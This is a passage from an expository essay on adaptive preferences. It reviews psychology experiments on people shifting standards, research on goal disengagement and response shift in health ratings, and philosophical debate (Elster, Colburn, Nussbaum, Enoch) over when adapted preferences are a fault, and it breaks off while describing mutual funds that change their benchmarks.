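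Uhlmann and Cohen reported this pattern. Participants changed their view of what the job required to match whatever strengths the applicant of the preferred sex had, rather than seeing the male and female applicants as having different strengths and weaknesses. Those who did this also thought themselves more objective, which suggests that they were sincere, as we would expect from Kunda's account.

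When participants committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared. This supports the idea that changing the criteria caused the discrimination. If participants had chosen the male applicant first and mentioned criteria only to excuse the choice, committing to criteria should have made less difference, because they could have found another excuse.

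### The result that changed direction

Uhlmann helped to repeat some of this work in *Creative destruction in science* (2020), by Tierney, Hardy and colleagues. The team combined materials from the first of the 2005 experiments and from a 2007 follow-up by Uhlmann and Cohen. They used a much larger sample and registered their predictions and analyses in advance.

Men now slightly favoured the female candidate for police chief (d = −0.128, where a negative number means a preference for the woman). If we picked one man's rating of each candidate at random, the woman's rating would be higher about 54 times in 100. Women showed practically no preference overall (d = 0.018). Of 194 scientists surveyed, 184 had predicted that men would discriminate against the female candidate.

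The candidate's sex also had no overall effect on which criteria people thought important. But among participants who considered themselves very objective, the criteria shifted in the woman's favour, the opposite of the 2005 result.

Tierney and colleagues think the best explanation is that participants have learned to recognise such studies. Those who had taken part in a similar study before and those who strongly rejected sexist beliefs were more likely to favour the woman. If men were mainly trying not to look sexist to the researchers, the experiment shows how people manage their reputations but is little evidence of how they choose employees when no researcher is watching.

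The reversal does not by itself refute the theory that people adjust criteria to suit a favourite. If the favourite is now the woman, the criteria should shift in her favour, as they did among participants who thought themselves objective. But men as a whole favoured the woman without any general shift in criteria, although the theory predicts one. Their preference may have been too slight to produce a detectable shift. The 2005 finding now has little direct support, and the result for the self-described objective participants is one of many comparisons in a complicated study.

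The researchers also threatened the self-image of some participants and boosted that of others. Threatened men became less favourable to the woman, although they did not come to prefer the man. This fits the idea that a blow to self-esteem affects how people judge others, as in the word-test experiments, but judging a candidate more harshly isn't evidence that the men changed their standard.

### Committing to a standard beforehand

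Tierney and colleagues did not repeat the experiment in which people chose criteria before learning the applicant's sex, so their failure to replicate the bias doesn't show that this remedy is useless. It does make the original demonstration harder to rely on, because there may be no reliable bias for the remedy to remove.

Better evidence comes from an experiment on child care by Charles Ebersole (2019), which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed. Participants read about two studies that compared day care with care at home. One had assigned children at random and the other had matched similar children statistically, and the two reached different conclusions. Participants who judged the methods only after seeing the results preferred the one that supported what they already believed. Others had also said which method they thought more valid before they saw any results, and their beliefs did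 not affect their later judgments. Ebersole had registered this prediction in advance and used a large sample.

An earlier experiment by Anthony Bastardi, Uhlmann and Lee Ross had found that people who believed home care was better, but planned to use day care, favoured whichever method made day care look harmless. In Ebersole's larger sample, however, such people favoured the method that supported their beliefs rather than their hopes. So committing to a standard can stop people from bending it even when they don't want to. It also restrains people who trust a method less because it gave a surprising answer, though their doubt may be reasonable.

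Commitment works in these experiments because people choose a standard before they know whom or what it will favour. The people in the 1989 study who listed their own criteria before rating themselves already knew their own strengths, so they could write down a flattering list as easily as they could think of one. Self-ratings were lower only when people had to use someone else's list.

The runner could have the same problem. Writing "3:30 by the official clock" in her diary before the race would make it harder to switch to moving time afterwards. But if she knows that she always stops at drink tables, she could write "3:30 of moving time" instead and keep to it. Writing the goal down would protect her from changing her standard later, but she could still pick an easy one. Her club could solve this by deciding which time counts for everyone.

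A fixed standard also makes it harder to learn. A hiring committee may realise from an applicant's unusual experience that its criteria left out something important. If it must ignore this, it will sometimes reject the best person. It could instead add the criterion, write down why, and reconsider every other applicant by it. This allows an honest revision but makes a self-serving one less useful, because a criterion invented for one candidate may turn out to favour another.

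### Whether people need a personal stake

The most consistent evidence, from several methods, is for the condition that people can redefine a word only if its meaning is vague enough to allow it. Logg and colleagues found that even people with a motive to flatter themselves did so less, or not at all, once the standard was clear. This fits the earlier worked example, in which the runner switched clocks only when a vague, private goal made the distortion easy.

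The role of a personal stake is less certain. The small experiments by Dunning and colleagues suggest that people become more self-serving when they are about to be judged or have just failed. But in the child-care experiment, parents who had chosen day care or home care were no more biased than people who merely expected to have children. Dissonance theory predicts that the parents would be more biased, because they have a decision to defend. One possible explanation is that a stake matters most when it involves someone's competence, which a word test threatens more obviously than a study of day care does. Nobody has tested this explanation.

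These experiments also leave out the most important part of the runner's situation, because none of the participants had set themselves a goal, worked toward it and missed it. Researchers could recruit people who are training for a race and ask some to write down a target in their own words, and others to also specify which clock they mean. After the race, they could show all the runners their times on both clocks and ask whether they had reached their target. To test whether runners were interpreting the target in their own favor, they could also ask them to judge a stranger with the same target and the same two times.

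## Surveys and long-term studies of people adjusting to limits

Surveys and long-term studies can cover months or years, unlike most of the experiments described so far, and they deal with losses that no experimenter could impose, such as a disability or the end of a marriage. Because these losses are not assigned at random, it is harder to tell what caused what.

### Giving up a goal

*Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues, 2003) introduced the questionnaire used in much of the research on goal disengagement. People imagine having to stop pursuing an important goal and rate how true each statement would be of them, from 1 (almost never) to 5 (almost always). Four statements are about giving up the goal, such as "It's easy for me to reduce my effort toward the goal." The other six are about goal reengagement, which means finding other goals and starting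 work on them.

Among 115 undergraduates, those who said they let go of goals easily reported less stress, fewer intrusive thoughts about their problems and more control over their lives. Those who said they readily took up new goals reported the same, along with more purpose in life. Wrosch and colleagues argue that letting go spares people repeated failure and frees their time and energy. For example, a runner who tries for ten years to finish in 3:30 and never does is disappointed repeatedly and has little time for other goals, such as learning the cello.

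The questionnaire measures whether people give up effort and commitment, but not whether they value the goal less. None of the four statements about letting go is about whether the goal was worth reaching. A runner could agree that she lets go easily because she has decided that times are unimportant, or because she can stop thinking about finishing in 3:30 while still believing it would be wonderful. Wrosch and colleagues suggest that disengaging may help people see a goal as unnecessary for a satisfying life, but their questionnaire doesn't test for that change in value.

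*Individual differences in goal adjustment* (Kappes and Greve, 2024) compares Wrosch's theory with two others that explicitly include devaluation, or thinking less of a goal, among the ways people adjust. Kappes and Greve surveyed 433 adults using a questionnaire from each theory. The questionnaires from the other two theories correlated with each other at r = 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither had any noticeable correlation with Wrosch's measure of letting go. People who readily stop pursuing a goal are therefore not especially likely to persuade themselves that it matters less. But the other two questionnaires don't measure devaluation alone, since they also cover habits such as remembering that other people are worse off.

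Two long-term studies did track value directly, following a total of 364 people who aimed to complete a university degree. Researchers asked how they saw this goal and whether they were in an "action crisis", torn between carrying on and giving up. People in a crisis later came to see the degree as less desirable and less attainable. Those who thought it less attainable were also more likely to move toward a crisis, but those who thought it less desirable were not. This resembles the fable, in which the fox thinks less of the grapes only after failing to reach them. However, someone who spends months doubting a degree may also learn something true about it, for instance that it leads to jobs they would dislike.

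### Whether letting go helps

Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, pooled 235 studies of how people change or give up their goals. They looked at letting go of goals, taking up new ones, and general flexibility about goals. In their review, well-being includes life satisfaction and positive feelings, and ill-being includes stress, anxiety and depression.

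| Tendency | Correlation with well-being | Correlation with ill-being | Correlation with progress toward goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting go of goals | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Taking up new goals | 0.26 | −0.21 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| General flexibility | 0.33 | −0.27 | 0.16 |

People who let go of goals easily are slightly less distressed but no happier, whereas people who readily take up new goals are both less distressed and happier. These correlations are modest. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who is readier than average to take up new goals has about a 58% chance of being happier than average, and someone who lets go more easily than average has about a 54% chance of being less distressed than average.

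Riddell and colleagues judge this evidence to be of low to moderate quality overall. Most of the studies measured everything at one time, their results varied widely, and there were signs that some unfavourable results had gone unpublished. When they included only long-term studies and experiments, the correlation between letting go of goals and ill-being stayed at −0.12, and the correlation between new goals and well-being was 0.29.

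Happiness may lead people to take up new goals, as well as result from doing so. In two studies, Haase (2021) found that people with higher well-being later became readier to take up new goals, but no readier to let go of old ones. The correlations for flexibility are also hard to interpret, because most of those studies used a questionnaire with statements such as "I usually find something positive even when giving up something I cherish." A cheerful person might agree with that whatever had happened to her goals.

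Kappes and Greve found that people who let go easily had somewhat lower self-esteem and less confidence in their abilities, which seems to contradict the idea that letting go is healthy. One possible reason is that the questionnaire doesn't establish whether people's goals are out of reach. It may give the same score to a runner who drops an impossible target and to one who gives up whenever training gets hard.

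These studies also provide little information about which new goal people adopt. Riddell and colleagues count scaling back the old goal as a form of reengagement. A runner who now aims for 4:00 could therefore get the same score as one who takes up the cello, although only the first has lowered her aspiration level.

### What patients mean by "good health"

Health researchers have looked more closely at whether people change how they judge themselves. They call this a response shift. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, George Howard and colleagues coined the term in 1979 after evaluating a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but said in interviews that the programme had helped. Howard's team suspected that the programme had changed what participants considered dogmatic.

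Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, use a later definition by Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz, which separates three changes:

- **Internal standards.** A patient who used to call her energy "good" if she could work all day now calls it good if she can cook dinner. This is like the runner deciding that 4:00 is a good time, so it is closer to a change of aspiration level than to a change of clock.
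- **Priorities.** A patient comes to care less about physical strength and more about her family, as the runner might come to care more about friendships than times.
- **The meaning of a word.** A patient stops counting certain problems as part of her "health". This is the closest match to counting only moving time.

A change in what a person means by a word need not be self-serving. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* gives the example of patients who did not think of bodily symptoms as part of depression until they were treated for it. They may then report more depression because they understand it better.

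An unusual definition of health doesn't prove that anything has changed, either. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 studies that used interviews or similar methods, mentions patients who had urinary, bowel and sexual problems but didn't consider them relevant to their health. They may have narrowed their idea of health to feel better about it, or they may always have thought of health as being free of dangerous disease. A researcher who first meets them after treatment can't tell which.

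### Rating the past again

The most common way to look for a change in internal standards is the then-test, in which patients rate their present state and then rate their earlier state again. Suppose a woman rates her knee 6 out of 10 before an operation and 6 again a year later. The observed change is

6 − 6 = 0

and the operation looks useless. But when researchers ask her to look back and rate the knee as it was before surgery, she gives it 4. By her present standard, the improvement is

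6 − 4 = 2

She may have originally given the injured knee a 6 because she was comparing it with the week of the accident, when she could hardly walk. Now she is back among her teammates and expects more of it. The estimated response shift is the two-point difference between her original rating and her new rating of the knee as it was then.

Standards can also fall and hide a decline. A cancer patient might rate her energy 7 both before and after chemotherapy, but say afterwards that it used to be 9. By her present standard, she has lost two points of energy, and she has stopped noticing the loss. This case is more relevant to sour grapes because someone with lower expectations can feel successful without getting any better.

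The main objection to the then-test is that poor memory produces the same numbers. If the woman's standard never changed and she simply remembers her knee as worse than it was, she will still answer 6, 6 and 4, even though the operation achieved nothing. Sébille and colleagues list other possibilities. She may want to please her doctors, or assume that operations work and conclude that the knee must have been worse before. She may also be justifying months of painful exercises, as dissonance theory would predict, in which case her answer to the then-test would itself be a sweet lemon.

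Researchers have found some evidence of memory errors. In *Conventional and retrospective change in health-related quality of life of trauma patients*, injured people with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress tended to remember their earlier health as worse than they had rated it at the time. Patients' recall errors also agreed fairly well with their estimated response shifts, as we would expect if the two measures partly capture the same thing. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* reports an attempt to correct the then-test for faulty memory in older hospital patients, and concludes that faulty memory probably affects their accounts of their past health.

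Researchers can also describe an imaginary person's health and ask patients to rate it before and after treatment, so that patients don't have to remember their own health. If a patient rates the same description 7 the first time and 5 the second, her judgment has changed, though she may have learned something in between about what such a condition is like.

### How large the shifts are

*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, of which 130 (87%) had detected a response shift. However, the studies had tested for 4,868 separate effects, about 32 each on average, and found a shift in only 16% of them. A study that runs 32 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about an 81% chance of at least one false alarm. This is only a rough guide, because the tests in a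 real study overlap and their number varies. The 16% rate, which is above that 5%, is better evidence that some shifts are real, although it may also include errors of memory.

The typical shift was small. The median d was 0.22 in then-test studies, and median effects for changes in priorities or meaning rarely exceeded 0.15. Researchers detected changes in priorities or meaning in 7.5% of tests for them (a group that includes some shifts of unknown type), compared with 28% of tests for changes in internal standards. It is unclear whether people seldom change what "health" means to them or whether the methods seldom detect it.

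In *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026) report larger shifts among 171 patients who had surgery to reconstruct a knee ligament. One and two years after surgery, patients generally rated their pre-surgery knees as worse than they had at the time. The average shifts ranged from 3 to 18 points on scales from 0 to 100, so surgery looked more successful when measured against the later ratings than against the original ones.

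Marmura and colleagues also report that three-quarters of patients had a shift of at least 10 points on one or more of the six scores, but random error could account for many of these shifts. When planning the study, the team expected a patient's scores to vary by about 10 points from one occasion to another. If that is right, random error alone would shift any single score by 10 points in nearly half of patients. It doesn't explain the average shifts, because errors in opposite directions should roughly cancel out. A general tendency to remember the old knee as worse than it was could explain them.

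### Living with a disability

In a study published in 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities. According to *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. The same article mentions an earlier study in which over 70% of stroke survivors, most of whom still had some disability, rated their health as good or excellent. Researchers call such high ratings by people with disabilities the disability paradox.

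It is a paradox only if outsiders are right about how bad such a life must be. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* argues that healthy people tend to think only about what a disability would change and to underestimate how far they would adapt to it. People similarly fail to foresee their own recovery from a disappointment. If disabled people are accurately reporting lives that are better than outsiders imagine, their ratings are not evidence of sour grapes.

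A change in what people mean by "good" could explain part of the gap. People asked about their health tend to compare themselves with others about their own age, and they answer differently when they know they are taking part as patients. But according to the same article, research shows this can't be the main explanation.

*Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome* reports that these adults rate their quality of life more highly than others rate it for them. One possible explanation is that they have experienced less and so have less to compare their lives with. The review also suggests that caregivers may be comparing these adults' lives with their own, which seems no more reliable than the adults' own ratings.

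People may also answer a different question from the one researchers have in mind. *A Matter of Taste?* examines the daily lives of feeding-tube users with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. When asked about their quality of life, they named the good things they could still enjoy, without weighing these against the bad things or comparing their lives with life before the illness. Someone who answers this way can report a good quality of life while still minding her losses very much.

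Long-term studies suggest that many people don't adapt completely. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, a study of Australians with disabilities, cites earlier research in which becoming disabled lowered people's well-being, in some cases over the long term. Declines tended to be steeper for people who became disabled when young or old than in mid-life. Money and support from other people may also explain why some disabled people do well. If so, they do well because their lives are better, and they need not have lowered their standards.

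Someone who rates her life as excellent may still want what she lost. To find out, researchers would have to ask her that separately, or see whether she accepts a treatment that could restore it.

### Reports from people who have very little

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that we can't judge how well people are doing by how satisfied they say they are. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he thought a person who is hungry, ill and without shelter may still be fairly happy if she has learned to want only what seems realistic and to "take pleasure in small mercies".

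Sen's best-known example is a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. By his account, nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with about one widow in forty. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, so he doubted that they were so much healthier. He thought they had come to accept their hardship and no longer saw it as something to complain about.

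Other explanations are possible. Widowers could remarry much more easily than widows, and the healthier ones probably did so more often, which would leave older and sicker men in the group. A widow who depended on her relatives may have been unwilling to complain in front of them, or someone else in the household may have answered for her. Widows may also have defined illness more strictly, for example as being unable to work. A medical examination of both groups, with separate results for each age, could show whether the widows were as ill as the widowers, but not whether they had lowered their expectations or were keeping quiet. And a widow who thought her health was normal might have wanted treatment as soon as someone offered it, so the survey provides little evidence about whether her desires had changed.

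Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study comes closer to measuring desires. The study follows people born in Britain that year, so the analysis doesn't have to rely on their memories of childhood. According to LibreTexts, she found that young people's aspirations depended on their social and economic background. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation also strongly influenced whether they did.

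Leaving school doesn't necessarily mean that someone has stopped valuing education. A sixteen-year-old may leave because her family needs her wages, or because she correctly expects that people from her background will gain less from a qualification. The philosopher Serene Khader warns against mistaking such constraints and trade-offs for changes in what people want. David Clark, who reviewed the evidence from poorer countries, found only limited support for the idea that deprived people adapt by changing what they want. Offering pupils a grant to stay at school would help to separate these explanations, because those who wanted an education but needed the money would probably take it, while those who had lost interest might leave anyway.

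## The dispute over when an adapted preference is a fault

Suppose a sixteen-year-old turns down a grant for staying at school, and researchers establish that she has lost interest in education because people like her rarely get much of it. Showing that her desire has changed would not show that anything is wrong with it, or that anyone should try to change it back. Philosophers have argued about this since Elster's work of the early 1980s, and they disagree about what the fault is and who has it.

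### Elster's argument

Elster was criticizing utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare, and especially versions that measure welfare by how far people get what they want. The argument has three steps:

1. What people can have sometimes shapes what they want.
2. If this happens without their awareness, the resulting want is not autonomous, meaning that it is not properly their own.
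3. Satisfying such wants is therefore poor evidence that an arrangement is just.

The experiments on election forecasts and tuition fees support the first step, at least for what people say they want. But not every want that varies with circumstances fits it. Elster contrasts the fox with a man who wants to be in Paris when he is in London, and vice versa. Mongin objects that this man can always travel to either city, so his wants depend on where he is, not on what he can get. Learning can also look like adaptation. A farmer who returns home after working in the city may be ruled by habit, or may know more about both ways of life.

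The second step concerns the mechanism that changes the fox's preference. LibreTexts describes it as an unconscious reaction to the pain of cognitive dissonance.

An example shows how the third step follows. A utilitarian deciding who gets the grapes would consult the fox and find that he loses nothing by going without, since he thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he was convinced that he would have to go without. Similarly, if barring women from a race leads few of them to want to enter, the organizers can't defend the ban by citing a survey that shows this lack of interest.

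In his preface to Elster's book, Holton adds that if people could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them, so a utilitarian would have no way to choose between policies.

Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, describes an extreme case, an imaginary "preference adjustment machine" that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes her want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she is delighted that it is even. People's preference to be left alone would not rule out using the machine, because it can change that preference first. If satisfied preferences were all that mattered, we would have a duty to connect everyone to the machine.

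Zinke accepts that changing someone's preferences can be justified. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents might do well to interest her in painting. One possible rule is to satisfy the preferences people already have, and to change them only when that is impossible. But Zinke finds no utilitarian reason for this rule, and suspects that it depends on valuing autonomy. This argument supports Elster's view that wants need some further test, but it doesn't provide one.

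### Planning one's own character

Elster does not object to people who change their desires deliberately, as Stoics and Buddhists try to. In what he calls character planning, a person notices that she wants something she can't have, decides she would be better off not wanting it, and works on herself until she doesn't. In a passage Breakey quotes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Elster endorses the doctrine that freedom is the ability to "accept and embrace the inevitable".

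Breakey doubts that there is a sharp line between deliberately planning one's preferences and adapting them unconsciously. A man who burns his old photographs after a separation, or tells himself to grow up, is deliberately changing what he wants, though with far less discipline than a Stoic. If this counts as planning, many ordinary changes of preference are autonomous.

Elster suggests some signs for telling unconscious adaptation from deliberate change. People who adapt unconsciously tend to think less of what they can't have, and to go too far, coming to despise it when indifference would have been enough. People who deliberately change their preferences tend to think more highly of what they can have, and can stop at the right point. Mongin points out that ordinary utility theory can't distinguish downgrading one option from upgrading another, because its scale has no fixed zero. If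 a fox now prefers blackberries to grapes, he may have come to like grapes less or blackberries more, and his ranking is the same either way.

Overshooting is easier to look for, but Mongin notes that nobody had tested for it and that mixed cases would complicate a test. For example, a soldier might ask to go to the front in the hope that combat will make him braver, and then become recklessly indifferent to danger. He would have overshot, although he planned the change.

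Elster came to think he had been too optimistic about planning. In the preface to his book, he writes that there is "hubris" in the view that people can be masters of their souls. Some states of mind are hard to reach by aiming at them, as insomniacs find when they try to fall asleep. A Stoic who checks every morning whether he has stopped caring about a promotion may have the same trouble.

When it is hard to observe how a preference formed, Elster considers whether the person is free to do otherwise. If a woman wants to stay in her village and knows she is free to stay or leave, her wish can't be a way of making peace with having no choice. She could still be under other bad influences, such as a manipulative relative. The test also doesn't show that a woman who can't leave has adapted, because she might have wanted to stay anyway.

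Mongin discusses two formal tests in Elster's book. Under the first, we may presume that people are autonomous if they most want something they can't have, since they evidently haven't adjusted their wants to what is available. Under the second, a change in what is available should never reverse someone's ranking of two things. Elster thought that people became more autonomous during the Industrial Revolution, when they came to want a fairer industrial society than the one they could have. But in his example they also reversed their ranking of pre-industrial life and the industrial society they got, so the change passes the first test but fails the second. The example also assumes that people before industrialization had an opinion about a kind of society none of them had seen.

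Adaptation causes a similar problem for economists and philosophers who measure people's freedom by whether they want the options they have. A woman who has stopped wanting a job would seem to lose no freedom when her employer or husband forbids her to have one. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* argues that such measures can avoid this problem if they use people's preferences all things considered, which still reflect whether having an option matters to a person's self-expression. She may want to be free to take a job even if she would stay at home, because staying at home is then more clearly her own decision. But this solution seems to depend on her still caring about having the option, and a thorough enough adaptation could remove that too.

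### Hidden causes, reasons and endorsement

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) accepts that sour grapes undermines autonomy but objects that Elster never says what autonomy is. Elster treats it as a "mere residual", meaning what remains after we remove the desires that faulty mechanisms produced. So he can't explain what makes those mechanisms faulty by saying that they undermine autonomy, because that would be circular.

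Colburn also argues that a desire isn't suspect just because it arose unconsciously, since people don't normally decide to become hungry or sleepy. A desire can also be suspect even if the person who has it approves of it. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman described a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes but has learned to want to have only obedient desires. If she suppresses her reluctance, she brings her desires into line with what she thinks they should be, much as a Stoic does. But her reluctance may be more truly her own than her wish to be obedient.

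In Colburn's view, people are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. Covert influence undermines autonomy. An influence is covert if it can explain what someone wants only while it stays hidden. In an example Colburn borrows from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. If a viewer finds out, she may reject her craving, or she may find other reasons to want ice cream. Either way, the hidden images no longer fully explain a preference that she sincerely holds. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he knows that his only reason for thinking so is that he can't reach them.

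Colburn says that adaptive preference formation is always covert, meaning that its cause must stay hidden from the person. This works well for a fox who has changed his belief about the grapes, but less well for one who has lost his desire for them. Suppose a woman falls out of love with a man who will never love her, and realizes only later that hopelessness was the cause. She can know this and stay out of love. Colburn's claim therefore seems too strong, but the idea of a cause that must stay hidden still helps distinguish her case from that of the fox who changed his belief.

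Breakey would say nothing has gone wrong with her. He calls this kind of change "Hellenistic Adaptation", after the Stoics and Epicureans, who thought it unwise to keep desires that are unlikely to be fulfilled. It can be largely unconscious, as long as she is somewhat aware that she isn't getting what she wants. The fox goes further, moving from "I would do well not to want these grapes" to "nobody would want these grapes", and he has no evidence for the second claim.

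Luc Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that a person's preferences are coherent after character planning but not after sour grapes. As Colburn explains it, the fox lowers his opinion of particular grapes without reconsidering what makes grapes desirable, whereas a planner can also revise her reasons. By this criterion, the marathon runner has a case of sour grapes if she says that a time of 3:30 isn't worth having but still trains for a fast 10 kilometres and envies clubmates who finish in 3:29. If she has stopped caring about speed altogether, her preferences are coherent again.

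Colburn agrees with David Zimmerman's objection that Bovens was wrong to focus on the content of people's preferences and so missed important kinds of adaptation. A related worry concerns people who adapt completely. Someone who gives up a single ambition may still have attitudes that conflict with the change, while someone who has remade her whole outlook to suit her circumstances has none. It would be odd to be less concerned about the second person for that reason.

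In his 2009 defence of adaptive preferences, Donald Bruckner also disregards how they formed. Breakey reports that Bruckner counts such a preference as rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. Breakey illustrates the appeal of this view with Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis throughout her childhood because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult she loves the game, and taking it away would harm her, whatever her parents did.

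Because most people want to be happy, Breakey expects them to endorse giving up hopeless desires. He makes an exception for people who have misunderstood their situation. The Stoic Epictetus described girls who noticed that men valued them only for giving pleasure and so placed their hopes in their looks. Breakey thinks some of them would reject this preference if they knew what else could make them happy and how briefly admiration lasts.

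A lot therefore depends on what people know when they reflect. Nobody could pass a test that required knowing everything relevant about every alternative. If the test requires very little knowledge, a person can endorse her preference using the values she was raised with, and those values may be what worries outsiders.

### Goods that people stop wanting

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge people's lives by their capabilities, the valuable things they are really able to do or be, such as being healthy or educated. They worry that when people, especially women, have adapted to lacking these things, a utilitarian may take their contentment as a reason to change nothing. Nussbaum accepts some adaptation. She thinks a child who gives up wishing to fly is better off for it, but flying is not a basic human good.

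Critics call this approach paternalistic because it can use an outsider's list of goods to overrule what people say they want. Nussbaum accepts that her list goes against many preferences that women have, or seem to have, about their own lives. One reply is that capabilities are opportunities, so a government can open a school for adult women without making anyone attend. This answers only part of the complaint, because the government still has to spend money that the women might have preferred to spend on something else, and decide that their lack of interest isn't enough reason not to open the school.

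Breakey objects instead that many of the examples don't involve changed preferences. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad but something women had to put up with. Vasanti hated the abuse. On Breakey's reading, she had lost the belief that her wishes counted or could make a difference. If he is right, reformers can start by challenging the belief that nothing can be done, without having to overrule what such women want.

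Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, tries to take seriously both consent and suspicions about it. He distinguishes autonomy as having the last word about one's own life, which paternalism threatens, from autonomy as living by one's deep commitments. John Stuart Mill opposed state interference with Mormon polygamy because the women had agreed to it, and Enoch criticizes him for not asking how they came to agree.

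Enoch argues that adaptive preferences lack autonomy when injustice has caused them. This explains why the adapted wants of oppressed people seem more troubling than the fox's. But suppose one woman loses interest in university because the law excludes her, and another because she is too ill to go. They may have adapted in exactly the same way, but on Enoch's view only the first has a preference that lacks autonomy for this reason. Anyone who thinks autonomy depends only on a person's own psychology will find that hard to accept.

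### Four cases

Four cases show how far these criteria differ:

- The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't reach them, and doesn't realize that this is why.
- A Stoic fails to win public office and deliberately trains himself not to want it.
- A woman grows up where wives obey their husbands and have no paid work. She is content with this and doesn't want a job.
- A man deaf from birth has a full life among people who use sign language, and would not choose to hear.

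| When is the preference at fault? | Fox | Stoic | Woman | Deaf man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It adapted without the person's awareness (Elster) | Fault | No fault | Fault, if that is how it arose | Unclear, unless he has turned down a cure |
| It doesn't fit the person's reasons (Bovens) | Fault | No fault | No fault, if her other values agree | No fault |
| The person wouldn't endorse it on reflection (Bruckner) | Probably a fault | No fault | Depends on what she knows | No fault |
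| Its cause has to stay hidden (Colburn) | Fault | No fault | Depends on how she would react to learning the cause | Probably no fault |
| It accepts the loss of a basic good (Sen and Nussbaum) | Depends on how hungry he is | Depends on what he gives up | Fault | Disputed |
| Injustice caused it (Enoch) | No fault | No fault | Fault | No fault, unless injustice caused it |

The criteria identify different problems even in the fox's case, which seems the easiest. Bruckner could say that the fox would, on reflection, be glad to lose a hopeless craving but would not endorse his belief that the grapes are sour. In La Fontaine's version the fox is nearly starving, so Sen and Nussbaum might worry about his lack of food, though he would be just as hungry if he still wanted the grapes.

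The Stoic can meet all the criteria if he gives up only an ambition. The harder case is a slave who follows Epictetus, himself a former slave, who wrote that anyone who wants to be free should wish for nothing that depends on others. If the slave trains himself not to want freedom, he knows what he is doing, has reasons for it and endorses the result, so Elster, Bovens, Bruckner and Colburn would have trouble faulting his preference. Zimmerman called such training self-abnegation and worried that Elster couldn't distinguish it from healthy character planning.

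The fault may lie in the slave's situation rather than in his preference. Colburn describes a person who is always hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat as much as possible. He has no objection to how she formed her taste, but allows that something may still be wrong with her situation. Likewise, slavery wrongs a man who has made himself content with it, and we can say so without calling his contentment irrational.

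The criteria conflict most in the case of the woman. If she is like Vasanti and has resigned herself, she still wants something better, and there is no adapted preference to judge. If she does prefer her life, she meets Bovens's criterion more easily the more completely she has accepted her role. Colburn would ask whether she could learn that a lack of alternatives had produced her preference and still hold it for that reason alone. A woman who says openly that she was brought up to obey, and thinks her upbringing was right, might pass his test. Sen, Nussbaum and Enoch would still object, because she lacks important opportunities or because injustice formed her wants.

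The deaf man is harder to fit into Elster's account because he never had a wish to hear that he then gave up. He formed his preferences without ever having the option of hearing, but hearing people also formed theirs without the option of a life in sign language. If he has knowingly refused a safe and effective treatment, he passes the test of being free to do otherwise. If no such treatment exists, he can't pass that test, but his preference may still be entirely his own.

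Sen and Nussbaum's judgment of him should depend on how they describe the basic goods. If hearing itself is one, he lacks it and has come to accept the lack, but if the goods are communication and friendship, he already has them. The charge of paternalism is especially serious here because outsiders often underestimate how good life with a disability can be.

Breakey offers a way to respect these preferences without treating them as evidence of justice. A woman who has adapted to staying at home can refuse a job, and others should respect her refusal. But her preference made sense given her own prospects, so it is no reason to deny training to her daughters, whose prospects may be different. If she concludes that paid work is wrong for all women, she makes the fox's mistake. On this view, Elster's conclusion about justice holds even if her preference is autonomous. The deaf man can likewise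 turn down a treatment, but his reasons don't show whether others should have the chance to take it.

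## Organizations that change the targets they are judged by

Several of the philosophers' criteria depend on how a preference formed, which hardly anyone records. Organizations, however, often have to publish their targets, and the documents are dated, so researchers can check whether a target changed after a bad result and whether the new target makes that result look better. They can do this for thousands of organizations that have money or reputations at stake.

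Organizations write most of these documents for outsiders, so a new target may show what managers want investors or voters to think rather than what the managers think themselves. Members of an organization may also disagree. For example, a fund's marketing department can advertise a comparison that the fund's manager ignores.

### Funds that pick a new index

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires each mutual fund, which pools the money of many investors, to compare its returns over 1, 5 and 10 years with those of at least one broad market index, known as its benchmark. For *Moving the Goalposts* (2025), Kevin Mullally and Andrea Rossi collected benchmarks by hand from funds' prospectuses. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, reports that 1,050 of 2,870 funds changed benchmarks at least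 once between 2006 and 2018.

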